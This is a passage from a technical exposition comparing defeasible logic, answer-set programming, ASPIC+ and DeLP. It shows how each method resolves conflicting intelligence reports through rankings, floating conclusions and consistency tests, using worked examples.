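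Removing team defeat does not always make the logic more cautious. Suppose the courier's dinner invitation for that evening is a reason to believe that he dined in town, and the flight is an equally strong reason to believe that he did not. With team defeat, the logic accepts the flight and leaves the dinner undecided. Without it, the logic cannot prove the flight, so it discards the flight as an objection and accepts the dinner. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) shows that logics with and without team defeat can simulate each other, so a programmer can get either behaviour from either kind of logic.

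### Strict rules that depend on uncertain conditions

A weakness of the standard logic is that it treats a strict rule as defeasible when it has proved the rule's conditions only defeasibly. In the Vienna case, it therefore accepts three claims that cannot all be true: that the courier was in Vienna (v), that he met the buyer in person (m) and that the buyer was in Cairo (c). It leaves undecided whether the buyer was in Vienna (b). The result is the same as if the analyst had written the strict rules as defeasible.

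Adding the reversed forms of the strict rules removes this result. Accepting v now requires showing that m or ¬b is unprovable, but showing either requires first settling other literals in the same conflict. The logic therefore draws no conclusion about v, m, c or b. An unrelated report about a rented warehouse is unaffected.

*Interdefinability of Defeasible Logic and Logic Programming under the Well-Founded Semantics* (Maier 2011) describes another approach, used in Nute's later logic NDL and its propagating counterpart ADL. Strict rules can never be defeated, and the program lists sets of literals that cannot all hold together, such as {v, m, c}. In the Vienna case, all three literals are unprovable in NDL and ambiguous in ADL.

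These conflict sets can let a discredited report block another conclusion. Suppose it is a fact that the buyer was in Europe, one source denies this, and another places him in Vienna. Since Vienna is in Europe, {in Vienna, not in Europe} is a conflict set. The fact defeats the denial, but the denial still prevents both logics from deriving that he was in Vienna. Maier points out that reversed forms avoid this problem.

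### The well-founded semantics

An answer set is a guess that reproduces itself when the solver derives everything that follows from the reduct. The well-founded semantics uses the same operation without guessing. A larger set of literals deletes more rules, so it yields fewer conclusions. Starting from the empty set and repeating the operation therefore produces overestimates and underestimates in turn, which is why logicians call the method the alternating fixpoint. Here is the informant case with an unrelated rental record:

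```
 k         :- source1, not -k.
-k         :- source2, not k.
 meeting   :- informant_report, not -meeting.
-meeting   :- k, not meeting.
 warehouse :- rental_record, not -warehouse.
```

| Round | Starting set | What follows, apart from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | k, -k, meeting, -meeting, warehouse |
| 2 | result of round 1 | warehouse |
| 3 | result of round 2 | k, -k, meeting, -meeting, warehouse |

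Round 3 repeats round 1, so the procedure stops. Literals in the last underestimate are true, literals missing from the last overestimate are false, and the rest are undefined. The warehouse claim is true, `-warehouse` is false, and k, the meeting claim and their denials are undefined.

The well-founded semantics leaves the conclusions of conflicting defaults undefined. The rule for k applies only if -k is false, and the rule for -k applies only if k is false, so neither k nor -k can be settled first. The rules about the meeting depend on k and on each other, so their conclusions are undefined too. The well-founded semantics therefore propagates ambiguity.

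The result is different when a circle contains no default negation. The two informants who vouch for each other come out as not reliable, because nothing outside the circle supports them. Every program has exactly one well-founded model. For example, `p :- not p.` has no answer set, but it has a well-founded model in which p is undefined.

The original semantics treats -b as an ordinary atom unrelated to b, so it makes both true in the plain encoding of the Vienna case. With the reversed forms, v, m, c and b are all undefined.

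Every answer set contains everything that is true in the well-founded model, but a conclusion that belongs to every answer set may not be true in the well-founded model. In the sponsor case, both answer sets contain the military purpose, which is undefined in the well-founded model. Maier explains that the well-founded semantics, NDL and ADL accept a conclusion only if they accept the conditions of some rule for it. They accept neither sponsor, so they do not accept the purpose.

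### Translations between the two

The more direct of the two main ways to turn a defeasible theory into a logic program is to translate it rule by rule, a method Maier adapts from Gerhard Brewka. Strict rules stay as they are, and defeasible rules get the standard answer-set encoding, as in the informant program above. Maier also translates logic programs into defeasible theories. Each rule of the program becomes a strict rule with `not q` replaced by ¬q, and the theory gets a presumption `⇒ ¬q` for every atom q.

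The other method, which Antoniou and colleagues use in both of their papers, stores the defeasible rules as data and adds clauses that carry out the proof conditions. The main clause for the blocking logic is:

```
defeasibly(X) :- not definitely(~X),
                 supportive_rule(R, X, [Y1,...,Yn]),
                 defeasibly(Y1), ..., defeasibly(Yn),
                 not overruled(R, X).
```

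Here `~X` is the opposite of X, and `definitely` applies to conclusions that follow from facts and strict rules alone. Other clauses define when one rule overrules another.

| Defeasible logic | Translation | Semantics of the logic program | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL (propagating) | Rule by rule | Well-founded | Exact without defeaters, rankings or extra conflict sets |
| NDL (blocking) | Rule by rule | Well-founded | None: NDL can accept more, such as the meeting |
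| Standard logic (blocking) | Proof conditions as clauses | Kunen | Exact |
| Standard logic (blocking) | Proof conditions as clauses | Answer sets | Exact if no literal depends on itself; otherwise, every accepted literal is in all answer sets, but not always the reverse |

Kunen's semantics also has three truth values, but it makes a literal true or false only if a finite number of steps can establish that value. It therefore leaves the two informants' reliability unknown, as the standard logic does. Evaluating the same clauses under the well-founded semantics gives a version of the logic that recognises such circles.

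Maier reasonably considers the rule-by-rule translation more revealing, because in the other method the program contains the whole proof system. The match between ADL and the well-founded semantics shows that the two treat the same rules in the same way. The other method's clauses are mainly a way to run defeasible logic on a logic-programming system, and they work for both blocking and propagating variants.

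Showing that literals are unprovable takes a lot of computation on very large files. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces a variant of defeasible logic that avoids this step, and *Defeasible Reasoning via Datalog¬* (Maher, 2021) translates the variant into a database-oriented logic language under the well-founded semantics. The variant first collects every literal that might be provable, ignoring rankings and all conflicts except those with facts and strict conclusions. It then discards an opposing rule only if one of the rule's conditions is not in this collection.

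In the informant case, k is in the collection, so the meeting remains undecided even if the analyst ranks source 2 above source 1. With that ranking, the variant derives that the informant is not under hostile control, but it still counts hostile control as a reason against the meeting.

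## Ranking rules and sources to settle conflicts

In the three cases no source ranks above another, so most of the methods leave the disputed claims undecided. Analysts usually have reasons to prefer some sources or rules over others. They may trust a border record more than a new informant, or expect an exception to override a general rule. A system can use this knowledge only if it has a ranking, which somebody must write and maintain unless the system can derive it from the rules.

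### Specificity

DeLP's default ranking, specificity, needs no upkeep because the system works it out from the program. A set of literals activates an argument if the argument's conclusion follows from those literals, the argument's defeasible rules and the program's strict rules, but not from the literals and strict rules alone. García and Simari call one argument more specific than another if every set that activates it also activates the other, but not the reverse. For example:

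```
traveller  ⇒  hotel
diplomat   ⇒  ¬hotel
diplomat   →  traveller
```

The literal `diplomat` activates both arguments, because every diplomat on this list is a traveller, but `traveller` activates only the argument for a hotel. The argument against a hotel is therefore more specific, so DeLP concludes that a diplomat does not stay in one.

David Poole proposed comparing arguments by specificity in 1985. *The RatioLog Project* (2015), which used specificity to choose between candidate answers to a question, describes a revised ordering that can compare more arguments than Poole's. No version helps much when sources conflict. A flight record does not activate the argument from a passport stamp, and the stamp does not activate the argument from the flight record, so neither argument is more specific.

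When rules are ranked by specificity, every extra condition in a rule can change the ranking, even if the analyst doesn't intend it. Suppose an analyst notices that the informant's report arrived late and adds the rule `report, late ⇒ ¬meeting` to express a mild doubt. This rule is more specific than `report ⇒ meeting`, so DeLP now concludes that there was no meeting.

### Priorities and grades

An analyst can state priorities between individual rules, as with the superiority relation in defeasible logic. But 30 sources form 435 pairs, and the analyst may have to rank any pair that can conflict. Grading the sources takes less work. Intelligence services commonly give each source a letter, and a program can rank rules by the letter of their source. Some rules, such as "a person is where his phone is", are generalisations with no source, and somebody has to place them on the same scale as the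 informants.

This example uses three grades, with A the highest. A network log shows that a phone was in Vienna on Monday, and an informant reports that it belongs to the buyer. A border record indicates that the buyer was elsewhere.

```
d1 (C):  informant's report              ⇒  phone is the buyer's
d2 (A):  phone is the buyer's, log       ⇒  buyer in Vienna
d3 (B):  border record                   ⇒  buyer not in Vienna
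```

The reports are facts, so only the rules matter. The phone argument uses d1 and d2, and the border argument uses d3.

García and Simari give an example of a priority-based criterion that can replace specificity. Under this criterion, one argument is better than another if at least one of its rules outranks a rule in the other argument, and no rule in the other outranks one of its own. Here d2 outranks d3, but d3 outranks d1, so neither argument is better and DeLP's answer is "undecided".

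### Last link and weakest link

ASPIC+ can rank two arguments by their last defeasible rules, which is the last-link principle, or by all their defeasible rules, which is the weakest-link principle. Either way, it also needs a method of comparing two sets of rules, for which Lehtonen and colleagues give these definitions:

- Elitist: a set ranks lower if it contains a rule that ranks below every rule in the other set.
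- Democratic: a set ranks lower if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other set.

| Principle | Sets compared | Conclusion about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Last link, elitist or democratic | {d2} and {d3} | In Vienna, because d3 ranks below d2 |
| Weakest link, elitist | {d1, d2} and {d3} | Not in Vienna, because d1 ranks below d3 |
| Weakest link, democratic | {d1, d2} and {d3} | In Vienna, because d3 ranks below d2 |

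Under last link, the informant's poor grade has no effect, because another defeasible rule follows his report. This can have the strange result that greater confidence in a rule weakens an argument that uses it. Suppose the analyst becomes certain of the phone rule and makes d2 strict, adding its reversed forms. The last defeasible rule in the phone argument is now d1, which ranks below d3, so the system concludes that the buyer was not in Vienna.

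The case for last link is stronger in law. Suppose a weak rule classifies snoring in a library as misbehaviour, a strong rule denies access to people who misbehave, and a rule of middling rank protects professors' access. When a professor snores, the two access rules conflict, and the rank of the snoring rule seems irrelevant. In reasoning from evidence, doubt about an early step should carry through to the conclusion. In the phone example, only the elitist version of weakest link does this, so it is the most sensible of these choices for an analyst, although it takes more computing.

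In the Vienna case, the two principles give the same result because each line of reasoning has only one defeasible step, but the way sets are compared still affects the conclusion. Suppose the intercept has grade A, the passport stamp B and the flight record C, and the program includes the reversed forms. The flight record and the intercept together imply that the buyer was not in Cairo, which contradicts the stamp. Under the elitist comparison, this argument ranks below the stamp because of the flight record's grade, so the attack fails. The system rejects the flight record and concludes that the buyer met the courier in Cairo. Under the democratic comparison, the intercept's grade keeps the argument from ranking below the stamp, so the attack succeeds and the grounded extension leaves the buyer's whereabouts undecided.

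Elitist weakest link cannot rank two arguments that share their worst rule. If both start from the same grade C informant, neither ranks below the other, even if one continues with a grade A rule and the other with a grade B rule. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) describes a variant that ignores shared rules, which would settle this conflict in favour of the argument with the grade A rule.

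### Compiling priorities into an answer-set program

Answer-set solvers have no built-in notion of one rule outranking another. Delgrande, Schaub and Tompits, in *A Framework for Compiling Preferences in Logic Programs*, translate a program with priorities into an ordinary program that controls when each rule may apply. Suppose that, in the sponsor case, the invoice's rule (r1) outranks the phone records' rule (r2). The main part of the translation is:

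```
ap(r1) :- ok(r1), invoice, not -a.          a :- ap(r1).
bl(r1) :- ok(r1), -a.
ap(r2) :- ok(r2), phone_records, not -b.    b :- ap(r2).
bl(r2) :- ok(r2), -b.
ok(r1).
ok(r2) :- ap(r1).
ok(r2) :- bl(r1).
```

`ap` means that a rule applies, `bl` that something blocks it, and `ok` that the program may now consider it. Two more rules for missing documents work the same way. The strict rules `-b :- a.` and `-a :- b.` stay as they are.

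Without the ranking, the program has one answer set for each sponsor. With it, r2 can apply only after r1 has applied or been blocked. Only the conclusion that the buyer works for organisation B could block r1, and the program cannot derive that conclusion without r2. Therefore, only the answer set in which he works for A remains.

Delgrande and colleagues wrote a compiler that produces such translations, so the analyst maintains only the original rules and the priorities. A priority can also be the conclusion of a rule. For example, an intercept may outrank a border record unless the speakers knew somebody was listening.

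With fixed priorities, the translation only selects from the program's existing answer sets, and it may select none. The phone example has two answer sets, one with the buyer in Vienna and one without. The highest-ranked rule, d2, needs the conclusion of the lowest-ranked rule, d1, but d1 can't be applied until d2 is settled, so the translation selects neither answer set.

Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter proposed a less strict test in the late 1990s. In outline, it starts from a complete answer set and deletes the rules whose positive conditions the set does not satisfy. It then removes the positive conditions from the remaining rules and applies these rules in order of rank. The answer set is preferred if this process reproduces it. In the phone example, d2 is applied first and puts the buyer in Vienna, which blocks d3, and d1 then adds that the phone is his. This reproduces the answer set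 with the buyer in Vienna, so that set is preferred. Last link gives the same result, because d1's low rank does not count against d2. Every answer set that Delgrande and colleagues' method selects also passes Brewka and Eiter's test, but some sets that pass the test are not selected by that method. A program can also have no preferred answer set under Brewka and Eiter's test.

Brewka and Eiter also proposed two principles for any method of this kind. First, if two answer sets use the same rules, except that one uses a rule r where the other uses a higher-ranked rule s, the answer set with r should not be preferred. Second, adding a rule whose positive conditions do not hold in a preferred answer set should not stop that set from being preferred. The second principle is useful for a growing file because it protects existing conclusions from new rules that have no bearing on them.

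### Ranking whole answer sets

Another approach leaves the rules unranked and compares complete accounts by what they reject. Weak constraints do this with penalties. The following program for the phone example treats d2 as strict for simplicity:

```
report(informant).    report(border).
{ rejected(R) } :- report(R).
 phone  :- not rejected(informant).
 vienna :- phone.
-vienna :- not rejected(border).
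:~ rejected(informant).  [1@1,informant]
:~ rejected(border).     [2@1,border]
```

Each weak constraint adds a penalty to any answer set in which its condition holds. The first number is the size of the penalty and the second is its level. *LPMLN, Weak Constraints, and P-log* (2025) defines an answer set as optimal if no other has a smaller total penalty at some level and equal totals at all higher levels. In the optimal answer set here, the informant is rejected, for a penalty of 1, and the buyer was not in Vienna.

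Now suppose that a hotel bill and a taxi receipt, both of grade C, also place the buyer in Vienna. Keeping the border record means rejecting three reports, for a penalty of 3, while rejecting the border record carries a penalty of only 2, so the program concludes that the buyer was in Vienna. If the border record's penalty is on level 2, however, the solver rejects any number of grade C reports before it rejects the border record. A maintainer who wants corroboration among poor sources to count should therefore put all the penalties on one level, but must then choose their weights.

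Without the names at the end of the brackets, the solver counts identical penalties once. Rejecting three grade C reports would then add a penalty of only 1, and the result would again be that the buyer was not in Vienna.

The asprin system allows many other ways to compare answer sets. Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Preferences in Answer Set Programming*, describe its library of preference types, which can compare sums of weights, count literals or check whether one set of literals contains another. For example:

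```
#preference(rejections, subset) {
  rejected(informant); rejected(hotel);
  rejected(taxi); rejected(border) }.
#optimize(rejections).
```

Set inclusion ranks one account above another if the first rejects only some of the reports that the second rejects, and no others. Two accounts remain, one that rejects the border record and one that rejects the informant, the hotel bill and the taxi receipt. The analyst does not have to invent numbers, but still has to choose between the two accounts.

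Other types combine preferences. Under `pareto`, an account is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every listed preference, while `lexico` considers the preferences in order of importance. The system finds one answer set, searches for a better one and repeats until none exists. Analysts can use the library without knowing how it works, but anyone who needs a new type has to write a logic program that compares two answer sets, a role Brewka and colleagues call "preference engineer".

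### Conflict policies as replaceable rules

In most systems, the policy for settling conflicts is part of the software or the semantics. In *Defeasibility in Answer Set Programs with Defaults and Argumentation Rules*, Wan, Kifer and Grosof write the policy as a separate set of logical rules, called an argumentation ruleset. Their earlier framework, LPDA, uses the well-founded semantics, and its successor, ASPDA, uses answer sets.

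In both, defeasible rules have names, or tags. The analyst states which rules override which, and which literals cannot be true together, such as two different prices for the same ball. The ruleset uses these statements to define when a rule is defeated. For ASPDA, the translation into an ordinary answer-set program adds one condition to each defeasible rule:

```
vienna :- phone, log, not defeated(d2).
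```

The argumentation ruleset becomes part of the same program. Wan and colleagues prove that the resulting program has exactly the answer sets that ASPDA defines. Rules with alternatives in their conclusions need a longer translation. A typical ruleset has 20 to 30 rules, so a maintainer can read the whole policy. Different parts of a program can use different policies.

Wan and colleagues give two rulesets. The first comes from an older system, courteous logic programs, and counts a rule as defeated if a conflicting rule overrides it and is not itself defeated. The second imitates defeasible logic, where any conflicting rule that applies defeats a rule unless another rule overrides the conflicting one. In the phone example, both rulesets put the buyer in Vienna, because they compare d2 with d3 and ignore d1.

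The two rulesets differ when two sources disagree and neither is ranked above the other. Suppose two such sources disagree about whether the informant is under hostile control. The courteous ruleset defeats neither rule, so the program derives a contradiction and has no answer set. The second ruleset defeats both rules, so the program draws no conclusion about hostile control. The courteous ruleset therefore suits only programs in which the analyst has ranked every pair of rules that might conflict.

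### How rankings go wrong

Circular priorities arise easily when there are several reasons for ranking. In the sponsor case, one analyst may rank the invoice above the phone records because it is more recent, and another may rank the phone records higher because they are harder to forge. Wan and colleagues work through an example with this structure, in which two rules override each other and their conclusions cannot both be true. The result depends on the method:

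| Method | Result for sponsors A and B |
|---|---|
| Delgrande and colleagues' translation | No consistent answer set |
| ASPDA, courteous ruleset | Two answer sets, with one sponsor in each |
| ASPDA, ruleset based on defeasible logic | One answer set, with both sponsors |
| LPDA, courteous ruleset | Neither sponsor |

Wan and colleagues think the third result may suit cases in which priorities express confidence and a circle of priorities is a contradiction to discard. For an analyst it is the worst of the four, because it gives a definite answer that the program itself declares impossible. A few extra rules can find circles before they do any harm:

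```
above(X,Y)  :- overrides(X,Y).
above(X,Z)  :- above(X,Y), overrides(Y,Z).
circular(X) :- above(X,X).
```

Other mistakes are harder to detect because a priority has no effect until both rules apply and their conclusions conflict. A wrong priority may go unnoticed for years and then determine the answer in an urgent case. The maintainer can test each priority by inventing reports that trigger both rules, then running the program once with the priority as written and once with it reversed. If the answer does not change, the priority is either redundant or in the wrong place, as with a ranking between the flight record and the passport stamp in defeasible logic.

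Analysts who read the answer cannot see some of the rankings behind it. In TOAST, an online tool for ASPIC+, the choice between last link and weakest link is a setting, and changing it would reverse the answer in the phone example. Specificity is even less visible because nobody writes the ranking down. Analysts should therefore see results with and without the ranking. In the phone example, the answer without a ranking is "undecided", so any definite answer comes from the grades and the way the system uses them.

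Grade A is better than grade B, but the letters do not show by how much, so the choice of numerical penalties can change which sources win. With penalties of 1, 2 and 3 for rejecting sources of grades C, B and A, the hotel bill, the taxi receipt and the informant together outweigh the border record. With penalties of 1, 5 and 25, the border record outweighs them. Both scales keep the order of the grades, and nothing in the reports gives a reason to choose one over the other.

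Weakest link ranks an argument by its weakest step alone, so an argument with five grade B steps ranks equally with an argument that has one. If grade B meant that a step was right 80% of the time, and errors were independent, all five steps would be right only about 33% of the time. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) attaches numerical weights to rules and examines principles for combining them. Under one principle, if two arguments differ only in their final rule, the one with the stronger final rule should be stronger. Weakest link violates this whenever an earlier step is weaker than both final rules.

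Adding up penalties has the opposite problem, because it treats every report as separate evidence. If the same person forged the hotel bill and the taxi receipt, the program counts that person's deception twice.

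## Where the methods agree and disagree on the same reports

Changing a ranking can reverse an answer, and so can changing the method while the reports, rules and rankings stay the same. But logicians have proved that some of the methods described so far are the same method in different notation, which narrows down where the methods can disagree.

### Methods that match

Dung connected logic programs with argumentation by treating every default negation as an assumption that an argument can attack. Take again the program with two rival hypotheses:

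```
p :- not q.     q :- not p.
```

One argument concludes p on the assumption `not q`, and another concludes q on the assumption `not p`. They attack each other because each derives what the other assumes cannot be derived. The two stable extensions, one for each argument, match the program's two stable models, {p} and {q}. The grounded extension contains neither argument, and the well-founded model leaves both p and q undefined. Dung proved that, for every program without strong negation, stable models correspond to stable extensions and the well-founded model corresponds to the grounded extension. *Syntactic and Semantic Connections Between Logic Programming and Argumentation Systems*, by Sá, Dvořák and Caminada, describes a similar match between preferred extensions and regular models, which are three-valued models that make as many atoms true as possible.

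Dung also showed that if no atom depends on its own default negation, the program has exactly one stable model, which is also its well-founded model, so the choice of semantics makes no difference. The rule that a listed passenger flew unless the file shows a cancellation meets this condition. Two conflicting defeasible rules do not, because in the standard encoding each applies only if the program cannot derive the other's conclusion.

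The methods can disagree when an analyst wants only the accounts that leave as little as possible undecided. Sá and colleagues show that the result then depends on whether the software compares undecided conclusions or undecided arguments. In their example, one account leaves the statements c and g undecided and a rival account leaves only c undecided, so software that compares conclusions keeps only the rival. But the program has two arguments for c, one of which is undecided only in the rival account. Each account therefore settles an argument that the other leaves open, and software that compares arguments keeps both. So a redundant argument for c can change which accounts the software keeps.

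Assumption-based argumentation, a framework in which every attack targets an assumption, is even closer to logic programming. Each `not p` becomes an assumption, and a derivation of p attacks it. A set of atoms is a stable model if and only if the assumptions `not p`, for every p outside the set, form a stable extension. *On the Correspondence of Non-flat Assumption-based Argumentation and Logic Programming* (Rapberger, Ulbricht and Toni, 2024) extends this match to programs whose rules can conclude `not s`. If s is a fact, the rule `not s :- s, not p.` acts like a hard constraint that removes every model without p.

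DeLP is harder to match because its conditions on argumentation lines have no counterpart in logic programming. In *A Default Logical Semantics for Defeasible Argumentation*, Kern-Isberner and Simari (2011) cited Thimm and Kern-Isberner's *On the Relationship of Defeasible Argumentation and Answer Set Programming* (2008) and wrote that nobody had yet characterised warrant along established logical lines. They gave a sufficient condition for warrant in programs without strict rules. They ranked possible worlds by plausibility and compared arguments by their most plausible examples. An argument's examples are the worlds where the facts and all its conclusions hold. DeLP warrants an argument if its most plausible example is more plausible than every world in which the facts hold but one of the argument's rules fails.

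García and colleagues proved that a revised DeLP is equivalent to ASPIC+ with the grounded extension under certain conditions. The standard systems do not automatically meet those conditions, so they can reach different conclusions.

### Four methods, three cases

The table lists the conclusions each method accepts in the three cases, leaving out the reports themselves. The answer-set and ASPIC+ programs include the contrapositives of the strict rules, while the DeLP and defeasible logic programs do not. In the last row, the rule `k ⇒ ¬meeting`, where `k` stands for hostile control, outranks the rule that infers the meeting from the informant's report, and the two sources about `k` still rank equally.

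| Case | Cautious answer sets | Grounded ASPIC+ | DeLP | Defeasible logic (blocking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Nothing | Nothing | v and m, but not b | v, m and c, but not b |
| Sponsor | Military purpose | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Informant, equal rules | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Meeting |
| Informant, `k ⇒ ¬meeting` ranked higher | Nothing | Nothing | Meeting | Meeting |

In the sponsor case, defeasible logic can accept that the buyer works for A only after showing that the claim that the buyer works for B is unprovable, and vice versa. It therefore draws no conclusion about either sponsor or the purpose.

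In the last row, the answer-set program expresses the ranking by dropping the condition `not meeting` from the rule for `-meeting`. Two answer sets remain, one with k and no meeting, and one with -k and a meeting. In ASPIC+, the argument from hostile control defeats the informant's report and is no longer defeated by it. Source 2's argument that the informant is not under hostile control defeats the argument from hostile control, and the two sources' arguments about k defeat each other. Every argument about the meeting or k has a defeater, so none is in the grounded extension.

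In the first three rows, each answer set corresponds to one preferred extension of ASPIC+: three in the Vienna case, two in the sponsor case and three in the informant case. The well-founded semantics also agrees with the grounded extension in every row if its programs include the reversed forms. The difference between the two left-hand columns therefore does not come from using programs or arguments. An analyst who switches from answer sets to preferred extensions in ASPIC+ may notice no change in these cases, but switching from preferred to grounded extensions within ASPIC+ can lose the military purpose.

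### Floating conclusions

In the sponsor case, the methods disagree only about the military purpose, which is a floating conclusion. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta used such conclusions in 1991 to object to methods that compute a single sceptical set directly. These methods discard both contradictory claims before deriving anything from them, so they cannot reach a conclusion that each claim supports.

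A calculation supports accepting the military purpose. If each document is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, there is a 32% chance that exactly one is right and a 4% chance that neither is. Both cannot be right, because the buyer works for at most one organisation. Given this conflict, the chance that one of them is right is 32/36, or about 89%, compared with 80% for either document alone before the conflict was known. If both organisations nearly always buy for military purposes, the conclusion is quite safe.

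Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, objects to treating whatever every extension supports as a sceptical conclusion. In his main example, someone wants to put down a deposit on a yacht. Two equally reliable relatives tell him that he will inherit a large sum, but they contradict each other about which parent will leave it to him. At least one is wrong, and if both are, there may be no money. Horty thinks it would be rash to rely on the inheritance.

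The calculation about the documents holds only if their errors are independent, which an intelligence analyst often cannot assume. If somebody planted both the invoice and the phone records to hide a civilian employer, their agreement is worthless. A conflict between two usually reliable documents may itself suggest tampering.

Prakken's reply is that examples like Horty's contain hidden assumptions. Once these are explicit, they are extra information that defeats the inference, so there is no need to reject floating conclusions in general. In the sponsor case, an analyst who suspects tampering could name the two document rules r1 and r2 and add:

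```
invoice, phone records  ⇒  planted
planted                 ⇒  ¬r1
planted                 ⇒  ¬r2
```

Neither document then supports a military purpose, and no method accepts one. This reply is convincing if the analyst thinks of the assumption. Otherwise, a method that accepts floating conclusions will give the military purpose the same status as a conclusion drawn from undisputed evidence.

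*On floating conclusions* collects the examples from the literature and adds new ones. It proposes a similar compromise of accepting a floating conclusion by default but allowing specific reasons for rejecting it.

An analyst can accept or reject floating conclusions in either system. In an answer-set program, a choice rule that lets the solver mark either document or both as misleading produces a third answer set, in which the buyer has no known sponsor or purpose. The military purpose is then no longer a cautious conclusion. ASPIC+ with preferred extensions accepts the military purpose if the software requires only that every extension contain some argument for it. For intelligence work, the safer default is to exclude floating conclusions from the accepted list but show them separately, with the contradictory lines of reasoning that lead to them.

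### When doubt about one claim spreads

In the informant case, the four methods disagree only when the two sources on hostile control have equal rank. For example, in the version where `k ⇒ ¬meeting` has the higher rank, all four conclude that there was no meeting if source 1, which reports hostile control, outranks source 2. If source 2 outranks source 1, they conclude that the meeting took place.

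Defeasible logic with ambiguity blocking then accepts the meeting, since an objection that depends on an unproved claim has no effect in this logic. On the other view, an argument too weak to establish its own conclusion can still cast doubt on another conclusion. Makinson and Schlechta called such arguments zombies.

Ignoring zombies makes practical sense because an opponent who wants to neutralise a valuable informant could easily plant one report that he is under hostile control. If the analysts' own evidence is only strong enough to match that report, every claim that rests only on the informant becomes undecided under propagation. The doubt then spreads to conclusions that depend on the meeting, and in a large file with many connected claims, a few ties could leave most conclusions undecided.

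On the other hand, blocking treats an unresolved claim as though it were false. If the two sources leave an even chance that the informant is under hostile control, his report is as likely as not to be worthless, yet the program accepts the meeting without any sign of this. In the ranked version, defeasible logic yields "meeting" when the sources are equal and "no meeting" when the analyst raises source 1 by a single grade. Cautious answer sets and the grounded extension move only from undecided to "no meeting", which better reflects a small change in the evidence.

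The methods still disagree if hostile control is written as an undercutter instead of a rebuttal. In ASPIC+, a contested undercutter keeps the informant's report out of the grounded extension, while in a blocking logic it has no effect on the report.

Propagation suits conclusions that lead to action against somebody, because wrongly accepting one is harmful. Blocking is easier to defend for choosing leads, where a false lead only wastes some time. Governatori and Maher's logic allows both policies in one program, but somebody must then decide which conditions need the stricter test.

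### How a stronger objection can rescue a claim

DeLP follows neither policy consistently. It leaves the meeting undecided when the rules are equal and accepts it when the rule against the meeting becomes stronger. The dialectical trees show how this happens. With equal rules, the tree has two arguments:

```
meeting: informant's report                        defeated
└─ ¬meeting: source 1, so k, so no meeting         undefeated
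```

The argument against the meeting is a blocking defeater, and DeLP allows only a proper defeater as a reply. Source 2's evidence that the informant is not under hostile control merely ties with source 1's, so it cannot enter the tree. When `k ⇒ ¬meeting` outranks the informant's rule and DeLP compares arguments by rule priorities, the argument against the meeting becomes a proper defeater. The restriction on replies no longer applies:

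```
meeting: informant's report                        undefeated
└─ ¬meeting: source 1, so k, so no meeting         defeated
   └─ ¬k: source 2                                 undefeated
```

Source 2's argument is a blocking defeater, so the other side needs a proper defeater and has none. Source 1's evidence for k only ties with source 2's, and it is also part of an earlier argument in the line.

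García and colleagues discuss an example of this form and describe the result as seemingly counterintuitive. They add that one can also view it in reverse, as a case in which weakening an objection leaves a previously warranted claim unwarranted. This does little to make the result more attractive, because an analyst who raises the grade of a counterintelligence rule expects reports from suspected informants to lose support, and here they gain it.

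The example has another odd feature. DeLP accepts the meeting only because source 2's argument defends it, but DeLP does not accept source 2's conclusion. A query about k returns "undecided". García and colleagues show that two other conditions on lines can have the same effect:

- No argument may be part of an earlier one in the line. This can exclude a legitimate objection that happens to be part of something the same side argued earlier.
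- The interfering arguments must be consistent with each other. In an actual file, the objections to a claim may come from unconnected people, and each objection deserves an answer even if they contradict each other.

In their examples, such a condition blocks an objection to the defending argument in the tree for the original claim, but allows it in the defending argument's own tree, where it succeeds. DeLP therefore warrants the claim but not the argument that defends it.

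In the grounded game, the opponent in the informant case may answer source 2 with source 1's evidence for k. The proponent has no stronger reply, so the meeting is undecided with either ranking. García and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to keep DeLP's current conditions has to argue that the outcome with the strengthened objection is acceptable, and that accepted arguments need not defend themselves against every attack. Without such an argument, an analyst can check an important claim by raising the rank of each objection to it. If the claim then gains support, its status depends on this anomaly.

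### Consistency and closure

In the Vienna case, DeLP accepts that the courier was in Vienna all day and that he met the buyer in person that day, but not that the buyer was in Vienna. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, proposed tests to exclude such results. Let Cl(P) be the set that results from starting with the literals in P and applying the strict rules until nothing new appears. The accepted conclusions P must then meet three demands:

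- Closure: P = Cl(P), so the system accepts everything that its strict rules derive from accepted conclusions.
- Direct consistency: P does not contain a literal and its denial.
- Indirect consistency: Cl(P) does not contain a literal and its denial.

Caminada and Amgoud apply these tests to the conclusions of each extension and to the conclusions that all extensions share. The systems they list as failing include DeLP and an argument-based system by Governatori and others.

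On the Vienna reports, DeLP accepts v and m but not b, which they strictly imply, so it violates closure. Its conclusions are still indirectly consistent, because adding b produces no contradiction. Defeasible logic also accepts c, so it violates both closure and indirect consistency.

DeLP detects many conflicts that arise through strict rules. In an example from Caminada and Amgoud, John wears what looks like a wedding ring, which suggests that he is married, and often goes out late with friends, which suggests that he is a bachelor. Under the strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not. A system that looks for attacks only on "has a wife" may accept both that John is married and that he is a bachelor. DeLP accepts neither, because it checks whether the two conclusions lead to a contradiction when combined with the strict rules.

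However, DeLP checks only two conclusions at a time for conflict, so it can miss conflicts that involve three. Suppose three reports each place a different suspect on the same flight. The program contains the fact that the aircraft has only two seats, and a strict rule that if all three suspects were on board, the aircraft was not a two-seater. No two of the reports conflict, so nothing attacks any of them, and DeLP accepts that all three suspects were on board a two-seater.

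The Vienna case is also a conflict between three reports, and DeLP's answer depends on how the analyst words it. The same constraint could take this form:

```
v, c  →  ¬m     courier in Vienna, buyer in Cairo: they did not meet in person
```

If this rule replaces the two original strict rules, DeLP and defeasible logic both accept v and c and leave m undecided. Rewording the constraint has shifted the doubt from the passport stamp to the intercept, although the evidence and ranking are the same. If all the reversed forms are included, the three reports are treated alike under each wording.

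#### Must conclusions be closed?

García and Simari do not regard the failure of closure as a defect. García and colleagues report that the two consider closure and indirect consistency desirable only for conclusions that nothing can attack. If a defeasible rule supplies one of the conditions of a strict rule, it may be reasonable to accept all the conditions but not the conclusion.

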